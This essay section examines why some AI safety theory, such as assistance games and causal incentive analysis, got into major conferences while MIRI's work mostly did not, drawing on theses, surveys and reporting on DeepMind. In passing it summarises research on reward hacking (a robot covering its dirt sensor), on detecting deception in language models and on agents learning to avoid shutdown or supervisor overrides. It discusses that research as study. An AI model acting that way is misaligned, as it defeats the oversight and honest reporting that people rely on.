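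In the experiment, both committees read the same text, but a real student can revise a rejected paper and send it to a conference that suits it better. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the chairs of NIPS 2014 later looked for the 1,264 papers their conference had rejected and traced 680 of them. AAAI had published 72, ICML 33, and NIPS itself, in later years, 15. Altogether, 246 papers, almost a fifth of all those rejected, had come out at nine venues that the chairs regarded as top-tier. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) describes a paper that NeurIPS rejected in 2024 and that won a best-paper award at another leading conference in 2025, although its senior author said that the key contributions had not changed significantly.

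Researchers expect to resubmit rejected papers. Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025), in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, surveyed 2,385 people who had taken part in machine learning conferences. About 30 per cent said they sometimes avoid conferences that make rejected submissions public. Of the 411 who explained why, 235 feared that later reviewers would hold the rejection against the paper. People who planned to give up after one rejection would have little reason to worry about later reviewers.

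Persistence may therefore have put some safety theory into print. How much is unknown, since the published record leaves out rejections.

### Hadfield-Menell's route from CIRL to MIT

Dylan Hadfield-Menell's career seems largely to fit this explanation. He was lead author on CIRL as a doctoral student, followed it with more conference papers, combined them in a thesis in 2021 and joined MIT's faculty that summer. He is now an associate professor there and runs its Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to Boston University's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*.

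Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adapts material from eight papers. He was the first author of three, and Lawrence Chan, Dhruv Malik, Smitha Milli, Ellis Ratner and Simon Zhuang each led one of the others. In the acknowledgements he thanks both undergraduate and graduate students. Together the papers extend CIRL's case for machines that are uncertain about their goals. They include a proof that a machine which optimises a fixed but incomplete description of what people want can, under general conditions, cause those people arbitrarily large losses.

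The work with Chan drops CIRL's assumption that the person knows from the start what they want. Someone who has never tasted coffee or tea has to try both, and a robot that treats their first choice as a settled preference may keep making the wrong drink. The person can instead use their choices as a code to tell the robot what they have learned so far. This can work as well as any method if the robot reads the code correctly, but arbitrarily badly if it doesn't.

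The pressure to publish may have favoured assistance games partly because the theory divides easily into conference papers. Each relaxed assumption can become a paper with its own first author, which suits a group of students. A single long result such as *Logical Induction* is harder to divide among them.

Hadfield-Menell's choice of subject fits the explanation less well. He told AXRP that earlier in his doctorate he had worked on motion planning, the problem of how a robot should move. That was an established part of robotics, and a student who only wanted papers had little reason to leave it. After he changed subject, though, he did write with reviewers in mind. He said that the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals to a machine were probably part of the motivation for CIRL, but not something that "you could get through peer review in 2015". The need for an accepted paper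 seems to have affected how he presented the idea more than which idea he chose.

Hadfield-Menell also received training during his doctorate. In his thesis, he thanks Russell for guidance on writing clearly and persuasively, and Dragan for teaching him to be experimentally rigorous. Students at Berkeley had both a reason to publish and people to show them how, and one career is not enough evidence to tell which mattered more.

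### Carey's thesis and the limits of its models

Ryan Carey submitted a doctoral thesis in statistics, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), at Oxford in June 2024. It is built from three papers. One is an extended version of *Agent Incentives*. Another, published by the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2023, is about when a shutdown button protects the person who holds it. Carey and Everitt proved that three conditions are enough: the machine obeys an instruction to shut down; it is cautious, so that shutting down does no harm on average; and the person is vigilant, pressing the button whenever letting the machine continue would be worse for them than shutdown. The third paper is about which observations can improve a decision when an agent may forget what it knew earlier.

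That paper and the extended version of *Agent Incentives* were still under review when Carey submitted the thesis, so Oxford did not require every chapter to have been accepted by a venue first. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the last paper later in 2024, according to the index ML Anthology. Carey also co-wrote three papers for AAAI in 2022 that did not become chapters, so the degree alone does not explain how much he published.

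The thesis ends with a discussion of what the models cannot yet do for safety. Carey knew of only a handful of attempts to use the incentive concepts in experiments. One reason is that designers seldom have the causal knowledge they need. To stop a recommender system from manipulating its users, they would need either the system's own model of how posts change opinions or data on how opinions develop naturally. Most leading systems did not use explicit causal models, and the data could be expensive. Jon Richens and Tom Everitt have proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. Carey replies that real systems do not cope with every change. What they have learned may also be spread over millions of numerical weights, where designers cannot easily read or alter it.

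Measurement is a further problem. Everitt and colleagues had already acknowledged that their diagrams do not measure how strong an incentive is, and Carey explains that data may not help, because the definitions compare two situations that cannot both occur. In his example of a lawn sprinkler, with the numbers adapted here, grass thrives in 90 per cent of trials with the sprinkler on and in 10 per cent with it off. Perhaps 90 per cent of lawns need the water, and watering ruins the other 10 per cent. Or perhaps 80 per cent need the water, 10 per cent thrive either way and 10 per cent never thrive. The sprinkler harms one lawn in ten in the first case and none in the second, but both cases produce the same experimental results, because nobody can water a lawn and leave it dry at the same time.

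The instrumental control incentive has the same difficulty, because it is defined by comparing actual clicks with hypothetical ones. To measure its strength, researchers would have to make further assumptions or find definitions that are easier to test.

Carey advises starting from a safety problem, such as keeping control of a machine, and using incentive concepts where they come up, rather than developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. His advice fits the suspicion that the need to publish favours results that reviewers can check. A reviewer can verify that a test on a diagram is complete without asking whether it makes any machine safer. But Carey does not blame the need to publish, and a mathematician with no degree to earn might well have started from the concepts too.

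### Students among the causal incentive authors

Carey belonged to the Causal Incentives Working Group, most of whose members were at universities. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), the slides of a conference tutorial, lists 13 members. Two, Everitt and Richens, worked at Google DeepMind, and the other 11 were at universities, five of them at Oxford. The slides give affiliations but not positions, so at most 11 members could have been doctoral students in July 2023, and Carey and Lewis Hammond certainly were.

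First authorship is a better guide to who did the work. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists 20 papers up to 2024, 16 of which appeared at conferences or in journals. Carey or Hammond led or jointly led five of the 16. James Fox, Francis Rhys Ward and Eric Langlois were the first authors of another five. Given their university affiliations, these three were probably doctoral students too. If so, students led or jointly led ten of the 16.

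This is a large share, but students are common throughout the field. About 40 per cent of respondents to Rao and colleagues' survey were doctoral students. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) found that students made up 37 per cent of the authors it analysed from a leading 2022 conference on language processing. Neither figure is directly comparable with ten out of 16, because students are more likely to be first authors than co-authors. Still, a conference that chose papers at random would also accept many whose first author was a student.

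Everitt, who already had his doctorate, co-wrote 14 of the group's 16 papers, including nine of the ten that students probably led or jointly led. Students may have done much of the work, but they did it with an experienced author who was not publishing to earn a degree.

### Effort, verdicts and self-selection

Doctoral students' need for papers explains their effort much better than it explains reviewers' decisions. Reviewers who cannot see an author's name do not know whether the author has a thesis to finish, and many of the papers they reject must also come from students who need publications. The incentive can increase the number of submissions and, through revision, their quality, but it gives reviewers no reason to find assistance games important.

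The Causal Incentives Working Group's list contains a small hint that a paper's subject matters even when the incentives stay the same. Only one of the group's preprints had neither reached a conference nor been replaced by a later paper. In it, Matt MacDermott, Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli used causal diagrams to define different decision theories, a subject close to MIRI's. One preprint is weak evidence, since it may only have been awaiting publication. One of MIRI's few conference papers supports the incentives explanation, since its lead author, Leike, was a doctoral student.

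Self-selection is harder to deal with, because people who want academic careers tend to start doctorates and might have written papers anyway. Carey was working on incentives before he started his doctorate in 2020, so the idea cannot have come from the degree, though he may already have been planning to do one. His CV lists a 2019 DeepMind seminar on "The Incentives that Shape Behaviour", and his thesis traces the research to conversations with Everitt that year at FHI, where Carey was a research fellow.

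People also kept publishing after they finished their doctorates. Everitt, for example, continued to write conference papers at DeepMind, which had its own rewards for publication.

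## The case that DeepMind's publication culture mattered most

DeepMind, Everitt's employer, did not award degrees, but for most of the 2010s it treated academic papers as a normal part of a researcher's work. On this explanation, causal incentive analysis reached AAAI and NeurIPS because the company paid for the time, supplied experienced colleagues and valued the accepted papers. This explanation is easier to test than those that stress Russell's backing or doctoral students' needs, because DeepMind later tightened its rules on publishing. If the explanation is right, fewer such papers should have appeared after the change.

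### Why a company paid for academic papers

DeepMind built its early team from universities. In *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, Smith (2023) quotes a former employee who said the company had "bought academia" by hiring professors and graduates who would otherwise have stayed there. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind, told Smith that the company had asked senior researchers and engineers to recreate an academic setting inside industry. He thought DeepMind needed that setting to build AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

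Researchers who leave universities often want to be able to go back. A scientist who spends five years on secret work has little to show a hiring committee, so a company that allows papers can recruit people who would otherwise refuse or ask for more money. The papers also make the company known to the next year's graduates. Google could afford this approach. Its cash let DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without worrying as much about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

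The policy brought DeepMind prestige. Smith reports a count by the search company Zeta Alpha in which DeepMind produced 12 per cent of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, ahead of Microsoft, Stanford and Berkeley, and behind only Meta and the rest of Google. The count does not separate safety theory from protein folding or game playing, so it shows the company's general standing, not how any one subject fared.

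It is less clear that DeepMind rewarded papers with promotions or higher pay. The former employees describe a place where publishing was normal, and one told Smith that the early premise was that people would only do research. They were speaking in 2023, after several had left because they disliked the newer emphasis on products, so they may have remembered the earlier years too fondly.

Safety researchers also had this freedom. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people who wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity joined organisations such as DeepMind in the early 2010s, which offered more resources, dedicated research time and prestige than a university could. By 2016, DeepMind researcher Laurent Orseau had co-written a conference paper on agents that people can safely interrupt.

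### Everitt before and after he joined

Everitt was publishing safety theory before DeepMind hired him. He studied mathematics at Stockholm University and then took a doctorate under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. His thesis was *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (Everitt, 2019). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

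Everitt's 2017 conference paper on corrupt reward signals illustrates the subject. A cleaning robot, for example, might earn reward whenever its dirt sensor reads zero. The sensor reads zero when the room is clean, but also when something covers it. A robot that learns only from the readings cannot tell the two situations apart and may cover the sensor instead of cleaning. Everitt and his co-authors proved that, without further assumptions, no learning method does well in every environment of this kind. A year later, Everitt, Lea and Hutter surveyed the whole field in *AGI Safety Literature Review* for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). All three gave the Australian university as their address.

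DeepMind therefore did not teach Everitt to publish, but it may have kept him publishing after his doctorate, when many people move to jobs that leave no time for papers. The bibliographic page *Tom Everitt* lists at least 43 papers between 2014 and 2024, a period that covers his doctorate and his first years at the company.

In 2019 Everitt, Legg and two DeepMind colleagues, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, used causal diagrams to compare several proposals for safe AGI, including CIRL. They took the paper to a workshop at IJCAI. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which Everitt and Carey founded in late 2020, then moved well beyond the four incentive concepts of *Agent Incentives*. The group lists harm, deception, intention and human control among its subjects.

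Two of the later papers extended the method to deception and agency. In one, at NeurIPS in 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Everitt and two colleagues at Imperial College London defined deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. They gave conditions for detecting it in a causal diagram and tried them on language models. In the other, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, Zachary Kenton and his co-authors count a system as an agent if it would have behaved differently had its actions affected the world differently. Whether a thermostat passes this test can depend on whether its designer is counted as part of the system. The designer would have made it differently if switching the heater on cooled the room, but a thermostat already on the wall would behave as before.

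### What DeepMind added

Everitt's staff job gave the group a permanent organiser, whereas doctoral students eventually leave. He led researchers from several universities in Europe and North America, according to Stockholm University's *He became an AI researcher*. A professor could have done the same, but would also have had to teach and apply for grants.

If DeepMind's theorists published at conferences and MIRI's seldom did, though, a salary for full-time research cannot be the whole explanation, because MIRI also paid its researchers and gave them no classes to teach. Some other difference between the jobs must be the cause.

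One possible explanation is the movement of researchers between companies and universities. A doctoral student interns at a company for a few months with an experienced author, and both usually hope to publish a paper. Eric Langlois, who worked at both DeepMind and Toronto, co-wrote *Agent Incentives* with Everitt and led another AAAI paper with him. Pay also matters, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. MIRI had visitors and workshops, but could not offer students the same combination of pay and a well-known name.

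Internal review can also help a paper get accepted, because colleagues who have sat on conference committees can find a missing experiment or an unclear definition before an anonymous reviewer does. The same procedure lets managers stop a paper that reveals something the company wants to keep private, and the later complaints at DeepMind are about this use. A company can change the balance between the two purposes without changing the procedure much.

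A paper could be accepted without authors from both DeepMind and a university. Jon Richens and Everitt, both at DeepMind, wrote *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* without a university co-author, and it received an honourable mention for the outstanding paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A paper on players who forget their earlier moves had six authors from Oxford and Imperial and none from DeepMind. It won the best paper award in 2023 at TARK, a small conference on rationality and knowledge that had accepted the short version of *Logical Induction* six years earlier. DeepMind seems to have mattered more for the group's steady output than for whether a given paper was accepted.

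### Whether Legg was a sponsor

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind, co-wrote *Agent Incentives* and has long taken the dangers of AGI seriously. He counts as a senior sponsor if the term means an established researcher who backs work through co-authorship, money or public support. Hutter supervised both Legg's and Everitt's doctorates. ML Anthology's *Legg, Shane* lists papers Legg wrote with Hutter as early as 2005, and Legg and Everitt were both co-authors of the 2017 paper on corrupt rewards.

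Legg backed other safety work in the same way. He co-authored a 2017 NeurIPS paper in which people compared pairs of short clips of a program's behaviour and the program learned its goal from their choices. Companies later trained chatbots with methods derived from this one. By 2025 he led Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Legg's name was not needed for acceptance, however. Of the working group's 16 accepted papers, he co-wrote only *Agent Incentives*. His other three papers on the group's list are the 2019 workshop paper and the two preprints that *Agent Incentives* replaced. AAAI also accepted the paper by Langlois and Everitt in 2021, without Legg's involvement. It finds that when a supervisor overrides a learning machine's actions, some standard algorithms ignore the overrides while others learn to avoid them. Both papers went through the same double-blind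 process at the same conference. Two acceptances are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that a co-founder's name made the difference.

Legg's more plausible contribution was inside the company. A junior researcher who wants to spend years on theorems about hypothetical machines needs someone senior to agree that this is a proper use of a salary. Russell gave his students similar support by raising grants, but he first had to persuade outside funders, and do so publicly, while Legg could help from within a company he had founded.

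### Tighter rules after the merger

In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months earlier, and Google wanted a competing product, which became Gemini. One research scientist told Smith he had left partly because he did not know whether his fundamental work would continue after the merger.

Two years later the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish, having spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals. Strategically sensitive work on generative AI had to wait six months, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). The company blocked some papers altogether, including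 ones that revealed sensitive details of Gemini or compared it unfavourably with competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. It also blocked some that exposed weaknesses in other companies' systems, so as not to seem hostile.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This did not contradict the scientists' account, since both sides agreed that the policy had changed.

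The complaints are perhaps the best evidence that publishing papers had mattered for researchers' careers at DeepMind. One scientist told the newspaper that a ban on publishing was "a career killer". Researchers on high salaries at a famous company would be unlikely to say so if they expected future employers to judge them on their products.

A six-month embargo can delay a paper's submission by more than six months. Suppose a paper is ready for the NeurIPS deadline in mid-May and the embargo starts then. It ends in mid-November, after the ICLR deadline in the early autumn, so the authors have to wait for ICML in late January, about eight months after they were ready to submit. A rival may have published the same result in the meantime. A permanent employee can tolerate that, but a doctoral student who wrote the paper as an intern may have to submit a thesis with one fewer accepted chapter.

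Nolan links the new rules to departures. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, estimated that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind's share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that the decline coincided with the stricter rules, and its researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive.

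But much else changed in those years. Competitors offered very large sums, and people who joined OpenAI or Anthropic before their shares were publicly traded stood to gain even more. Of those who left DeepMind in the twelve months before Zeki's analysis, 14 per cent went to OpenAI, which had an elaborate review process of its own, so freedom to publish was probably not their main reason for moving.

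### Carlini's resignation and review at OpenAI

The new controls also affected safety research. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, joined Google Brain in 2018 and came under DeepMind's leadership with the merger. In March 2025, the month before the *Financial Times* report, he explained in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that he was leaving for Anthropic because it had become considerably harder to get papers approved. He thought that research on security flaws should be open by default and that DeepMind's leaders disagreed.

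Carlini's account also suggests that counting papers could miss some of the policy's effect. He wrote that outsiders might have thought he was publishing without trouble, but he had managed it only by forcing his way through whatever the rules were. A colleague with less standing might have given up, and nobody outside would have known. Carlini did not publish the details of his disagreements, so we can't tell from his account which kinds of security paper the company found hardest to accept.

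A former OpenAI employee gave Transformer a similar account of that company. He remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team, he said, concerned how a paper would look rather than whether it was right. A former OpenAI researcher said the company demanded much less support for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks.

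The employee thought the review affected which projects people were willing to begin, since nobody wants to spend months on something the company may never release. The two companies' procedures seem similar, though one source at OpenAI is anonymous and the accounts of DeepMind come mostly from people who had left or were unhappy. OpenAI had been more relaxed earlier. Jacob Hilton, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure.

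This kind of review happens before a paper is submitted to a conference. A paper that the company blocks therefore leaves no record of a conference rejection, and there isn't even a draft if a researcher never starts the project. Before 2023, DeepMind's interests mostly matched those of the conferences. Afterwards, DeepMind could withhold a result even if it was exactly what NeurIPS wanted.

### Reorganisation and contracts in 2026

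DeepMind moved further from its academic beginnings in 2026. In July the *Financial Times* found that the company had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors over the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some went to Gemini and others to fusion, genomics or enzyme design. Almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left. Pushmeet Kohli, head of the company's AI for Science team, said that for nine years the strategy had been to pursue "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. The team was now also building Gemini-powered systems to help scientists in general.

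The following month Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, with responsibility for Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app, Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Google also moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which led critics to fear for the team's independence, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. These changes may affect theoretical research, even though none of them forbids publishing it, because the person who decides how much of it to fund now also has to keep a commercial product competitive.

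In September the company opened the DeepMind Institute, which publishes work by Google researchers and outsiders on AGI's effects on society, with Legg as managing editor (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). The first pieces covered economic policy, global access, human flourishing and the transparency of models' reasoning. Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google wrote in the introduction that contributors would not always agree. The institute gives Legg another way to support a subject, but publication there differs from acceptance at a conference, where the company does not choose the editors.

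In November, staff in Britain objected to a non-disparagement clause in their contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had resigned in October over Google's military work and criticised the company publicly, although she had signed an agreement never to disparage it. Colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar terms. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a Google executive told British staff the company would not enforce it against former employees.

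Google dropped the restriction on former employees from new contracts but left it in old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. A spokesperson said the company had always encouraged open discussion of safety. One employee replied that a clause Google could not enforce could only be meant to intimidate people.

The dispute is more about public criticism than about papers, and a proof about idealised agents contains no criticism of anyone. *Agent Incentives* can describe how an algorithm might change people's opinions to win clicks without accusing any company of doing it. A researcher who measured the effect in a Google product could end up publicly criticising Google, and might consider that clause before starting.

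### The working group's papers after 2023

The group kept publishing after the merger. The table shows where its papers appeared. For 2024 and 2025, it includes papers members wrote with Everitt that were missing from the group's own list in April 2025, so the totals for those years are minimums.

| Year | Conferences and journals | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AAAI (2), AAMAS, SciPy, *Synthese* | 5 |
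| 2022 | AAAI (3), NeurIPS | 4 |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, UAI, TARK, *Artificial Intelligence* (2) | 5 |
| 2024 | ICLR, AAMAS, NeurIPS | 3 or more |
| 2025 | ICML | 1 or more |

AAMAS is the main conference on multi-agent systems, UAI the one on uncertainty in AI, and SciPy a conference for scientific software.

The three papers from 2024 are fairly abstract. The ICLR paper is the one by Richens and Everitt on robust agents. At AAMAS, Ward and his colleagues defined what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, in a form that researchers can also test on language models. The NeurIPS paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt, measures how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal. If predictions based on that assumption are no better than random guesses, the system is not directed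 at that goal.

In 2025 ICML accepted *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Everitt and others. They proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose each push has a 30 per cent chance of opening a door. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals, that the door opens at most k times in ten pushes or that it opens more than k times. If k is 2, "more than" is the better choice, with a 62 per cent chance of success. If k is 3, "at most" is better, with a 65 per cent chance. An agent that switches its choice between k = 2 and k = 3 must in effect have learned that the door opens on about 30 per cent of pushes.

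Everitt also studied commercial language models. In April 2025 he, Richens, Rohin Shah and others posted a preprint that measured how fully models from DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given. It concluded that most of them were not fully goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a later paper on the same question, cites the preprint without naming a conference.

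By these counts, output held up through 2023 and may have fallen a little afterwards. A drop from five papers to three means very little in a group this small. Carey submitted his thesis in 2024, and other students were presumably finishing too. The submission dates also limit the test. The ICLR 2024 deadline was in September 2023, only five months after Google announced the merger, and the ICML 2025 deadline was in January 2025, when the embargo may not yet have begun. The latest paper in the table is therefore weak evidence of how theory fared under the rules of 2025 and 2026.

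### Whether theory was exempt

The obvious reason for DeepMind not to restrict this work is that competitors would learn nothing about Gemini from it. The reported restrictions covered strategically sensitive generative AI and anything that showed Gemini at a disadvantage. A theorem about every possible agent contains no training methods or benchmark scores. Managers could approve such papers without hurting the business and still tell recruits that the company published.

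The timing of some safety publications fits this. On 2 April 2025, the day after the *Financial Times* story, DeepMind published its approach to AGI safety, and Everitt and Legg both co-wrote the long technical paper that went with it. The preprint on language models followed within weeks even though it compared Gemini with its competitors, so the company did not stop every comparison. It may have worried less about a comparison of goal-directedness, which customers do not look for when choosing a model, than about one of accuracy or security.

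Carlini's experience suggests that how freely a paper could be published depended on its content, not on whether it was called safety research. His work concerned safety as much as Everitt's did, but a working attack on a real model can embarrass a company or help a criminal, while a diagram of a hypothetical recommender system does neither.

If theory was exempt, its survival is not evidence against the claim that DeepMind's culture had produced it. Everitt could still publish, so he had not lost that reward. A stronger test would need theorists who lost permission to publish but kept their salaries and colleagues, and there do not seem to have been any at DeepMind. The change does show that the company's willingness to let people publish depended on its commercial position, and that theorists benefited partly because their work was cheap and harmless.

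The exemption may not last if the theory becomes useful. Applying it to a real recommender system would require the internal models or user data that Carey's thesis describes, and a paper containing either would probably need several approvals at Google.

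## The case for a nonprofit without academic career incentives

MIRI's researchers didn't need a company's approval to publish or a publication record to keep their jobs. The staff considered this an advantage, but they had to persuade donors of it. One potential donor asked what MIRI would do that Google, with all its money and talent, wouldn't (MIRI, 2015). The staff usually answered that a nonprofit could work on important problems that companies and universities had little reason to take up. If they were right, a thin conference record was an acceptable drawback.

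### What Soares and Bourgon said in 2016

In October 2016, MIRI took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money or careers (MIRI, 2016). One reader understood that MIRI was trying to avoid university incentives, and had heard that this was why its work seldom became journal articles. The reader asked whether that was true and, if so, why the work didn't fit.

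Nate Soares, the executive director, answered the part about journals. He thought the reader had either misunderstood him or heard an argument that Soares himself disagreed with. He believed MIRI's work fitted venues poorly because MIRI deliberately picked research that academia and industry seemed unlikely to do, and approached problems from a very different angle than the nearest research communities. Soares did not mention incentives, which Malo Bourgon, whom MIRI lists as its chief operating officer at the time, discussed in his part of the answer.

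Soares illustrated the different angle with decision theory, the study of rational choice. Philosophers usually ask which decision seems reasonable to the person making it. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which always holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is already inside. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the million.

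MIRI asked instead how to program a deterministic robot that reliably does well at such problems. If the predictor can read the robot's program, the designer's choice of program also affects the prediction. When the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a robot that takes only the closed box earns $990,000 on average, and one that takes both earns $11,000. A designer who wants the money therefore programs the robot to take only the closed box. A philosophy referee may object that the paper no longer addresses which choice is rational, only which robot is profitable to build.

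Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, described a similar gap between MIRI and most AI research. Other researchers usually ask how to build a practical system that achieves some result, while MIRI asked how anyone would achieve the result if they had some great capability, such as unlimited computing power. The previous year, in *I am Nate Soares, AMA!*, Soares (2015) had given the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. He wrote that even with unlimited computing power, he would not know how to program it to pursue that goal reliably. Research of this kind doesn't produce an experiment or a faster algorithm that a conference reviewer could evaluate.

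### How MIRI organised its researchers' time

Bourgon pointed out that university faculty also have to write grant applications, teach, supervise students and sit on committees. MIRI's researchers had few of these duties. An operations team formatted and submitted all the institute's publications, took on as much of the grant paperwork as it could, booked conference travel and provided food at the office. Bourgon added that the researchers did not face the pressure to publish that most academics face, especially early in their careers, so they could concentrate on the most important problems instead of producing as many papers as possible.

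The support staff made submitting a paper less work for a MIRI researcher than for most students, but formatting is a small part of that work. Someone still has to explain the result to unfamiliar readers and cut the paper to fit the page limit, and MIRI was short of people who could. Soares did much of the writing himself because he was fast, and he called technical writing one of the institute's main bottlenecks.

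MIRI considered hiring a senior mathematician to supervise its researchers, as a professor supervises postdocs, but decided against it. A lack of supervision did not seem to be holding the research back, and senior mathematicians did not seem more likely to have the right mathematical intuitions. Those reasons may have been sound for the theorems, but the decision left MIRI's researchers without the kind of training in writing papers that Russell and Dragan gave Hadfield-Menell.

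MIRI's research fellows held permanent posts, which Bourgon compared to faculty jobs, so they had little personal reason to publish papers. Assistant research fellows had terms of one or two years, like postdocs, and might have needed papers to find their next job, but in 2016 MIRI employed six fellows and only one assistant.

### Soares's plans to publish more

MIRI had earlier cared more about publication. When Soares became executive director in June 2015, he wrote that publishing more and engaging with academics were "very high on my priority list". He named two obstacles. One was that several journals had rejected MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation", since people had thought the subject rather kooky until 2014. He expected this to become less of a problem. The other obstacle was time. MIRI's three researchers were running workshops, assessing possible recruits and attending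 conferences as well as doing research, writing it up and trying to get it published.

Publication lists leave out rejected papers, but Soares's account shows that MIRI did submit papers and that journals turned some down. His account is one-sided, since he did not name the papers or quote the reviewers, and authors seldom blame a rejection on the quality of their work. The suspicion he described was real, though. In 2025 Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how AI models work internally, told Transformer that academics had seen people worried about existential risk much as they would see someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

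MIRI itself had reasons to publish, even if its researchers didn't, and university departments count papers for much the same reasons. Soares measured MIRI's success partly by the number of papers it had in conferences and journals and, separately, the number at prestigious ones. He also tracked progress on the core problems, but thought that measure was too fuzzy to use without concrete numbers. And he believed that many donors were excited to see peer-reviewed papers.

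A month later, Soares (2015) told donors that the three-person team had published five papers at four conferences in the previous year, had two more accepted, and had written about ten technical reports. That is respectable for three people with so many other jobs, though he did not say how many of the papers were in main tracks.

By the following autumn Soares had changed his emphasis. When someone asked about MIRI's biggest mistake of 2016, he answered that it had probably spent too much time writing up results and research proposals. He thought *Logical Induction* was important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less, and faster. A doctoral supervisor would be unlikely to say this to a student whose best result was not yet in print.

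### Incentives or choice of problem

Soares attributed the thin record to MIRI's choice of problems, while Bourgon praised MIRI's lack of career incentives. Rob Bensinger, who managed MIRI's research communications, connected the two in the comments on a MIRI fundraising post from the same autumn. He wrote that a nonprofit can prioritize work that suits neither industry's need for profit nor academia's need for papers. It would make no sense for MIRI to recreate the pressure to publish, he added, because its researchers would then be better off at a university. On this account, incentives act when researchers choose what to work on. Reviewers then respond to the subject, and may treat a MIRI author as they would anyone else.

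If MIRI's choice of problems kept its work out of NeurIPS, a bonus for each accepted paper would have worked only by tempting researchers to switch to other problems, which MIRI wanted to avoid. A modest bonus would have brought the same theorems to NeurIPS if MIRI had simply lacked a reason to write papers.

Bensinger's own examples suggest that both effects were present. He thought *Logical Induction* was useful in itself and likely to attract academic collaborators, so MIRI was submitting it. Another MIRI project, "Optimal Predictors", also dealt with estimating the answers to mathematical questions too hard to work out. Bensinger considered it useful research but not much help in building relationships with academics, and said only that MIRI might revise it for publication at some point. It was missing from the journals because nobody had yet submitted it. A student with the same results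 would have had a good reason to revise them at once.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether MIRI chose its problems well, because an institute that seeks out questions other researchers consider unpromising should expect those researchers to reject its papers, good or bad. One critic in the comments accepted that MIRI might not be aiming for publications. But he also found little evidence of success by other measures, such as endorsements from academics or interest from companies, and thought this was not enough for an organisation that spent about $2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's recent mixed assessment of MIRI's papers also worried him.

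Soares replied that MIRI had been thinking about these problems for over a decade, so its conclusions depended on long chains of reasoning, and that its topics looked unimportant or intractable from the usual point of view. The critic answered that this made MIRI sound more like "a mystical tradition" than a research group. He had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, but he lost and the money went to MIRI.

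The exchange also revealed a drawback of MIRI's independence. Soares acknowledged that a newcomer would need the equivalent of several university courses to understand the existing work on AI alignment, and that nobody had written the textbooks. Academic papers are not textbooks, but having to satisfy strangers within eight pages at least makes an author decide what they need to know, a decision that researchers who talk mainly to colleagues can put off for years.

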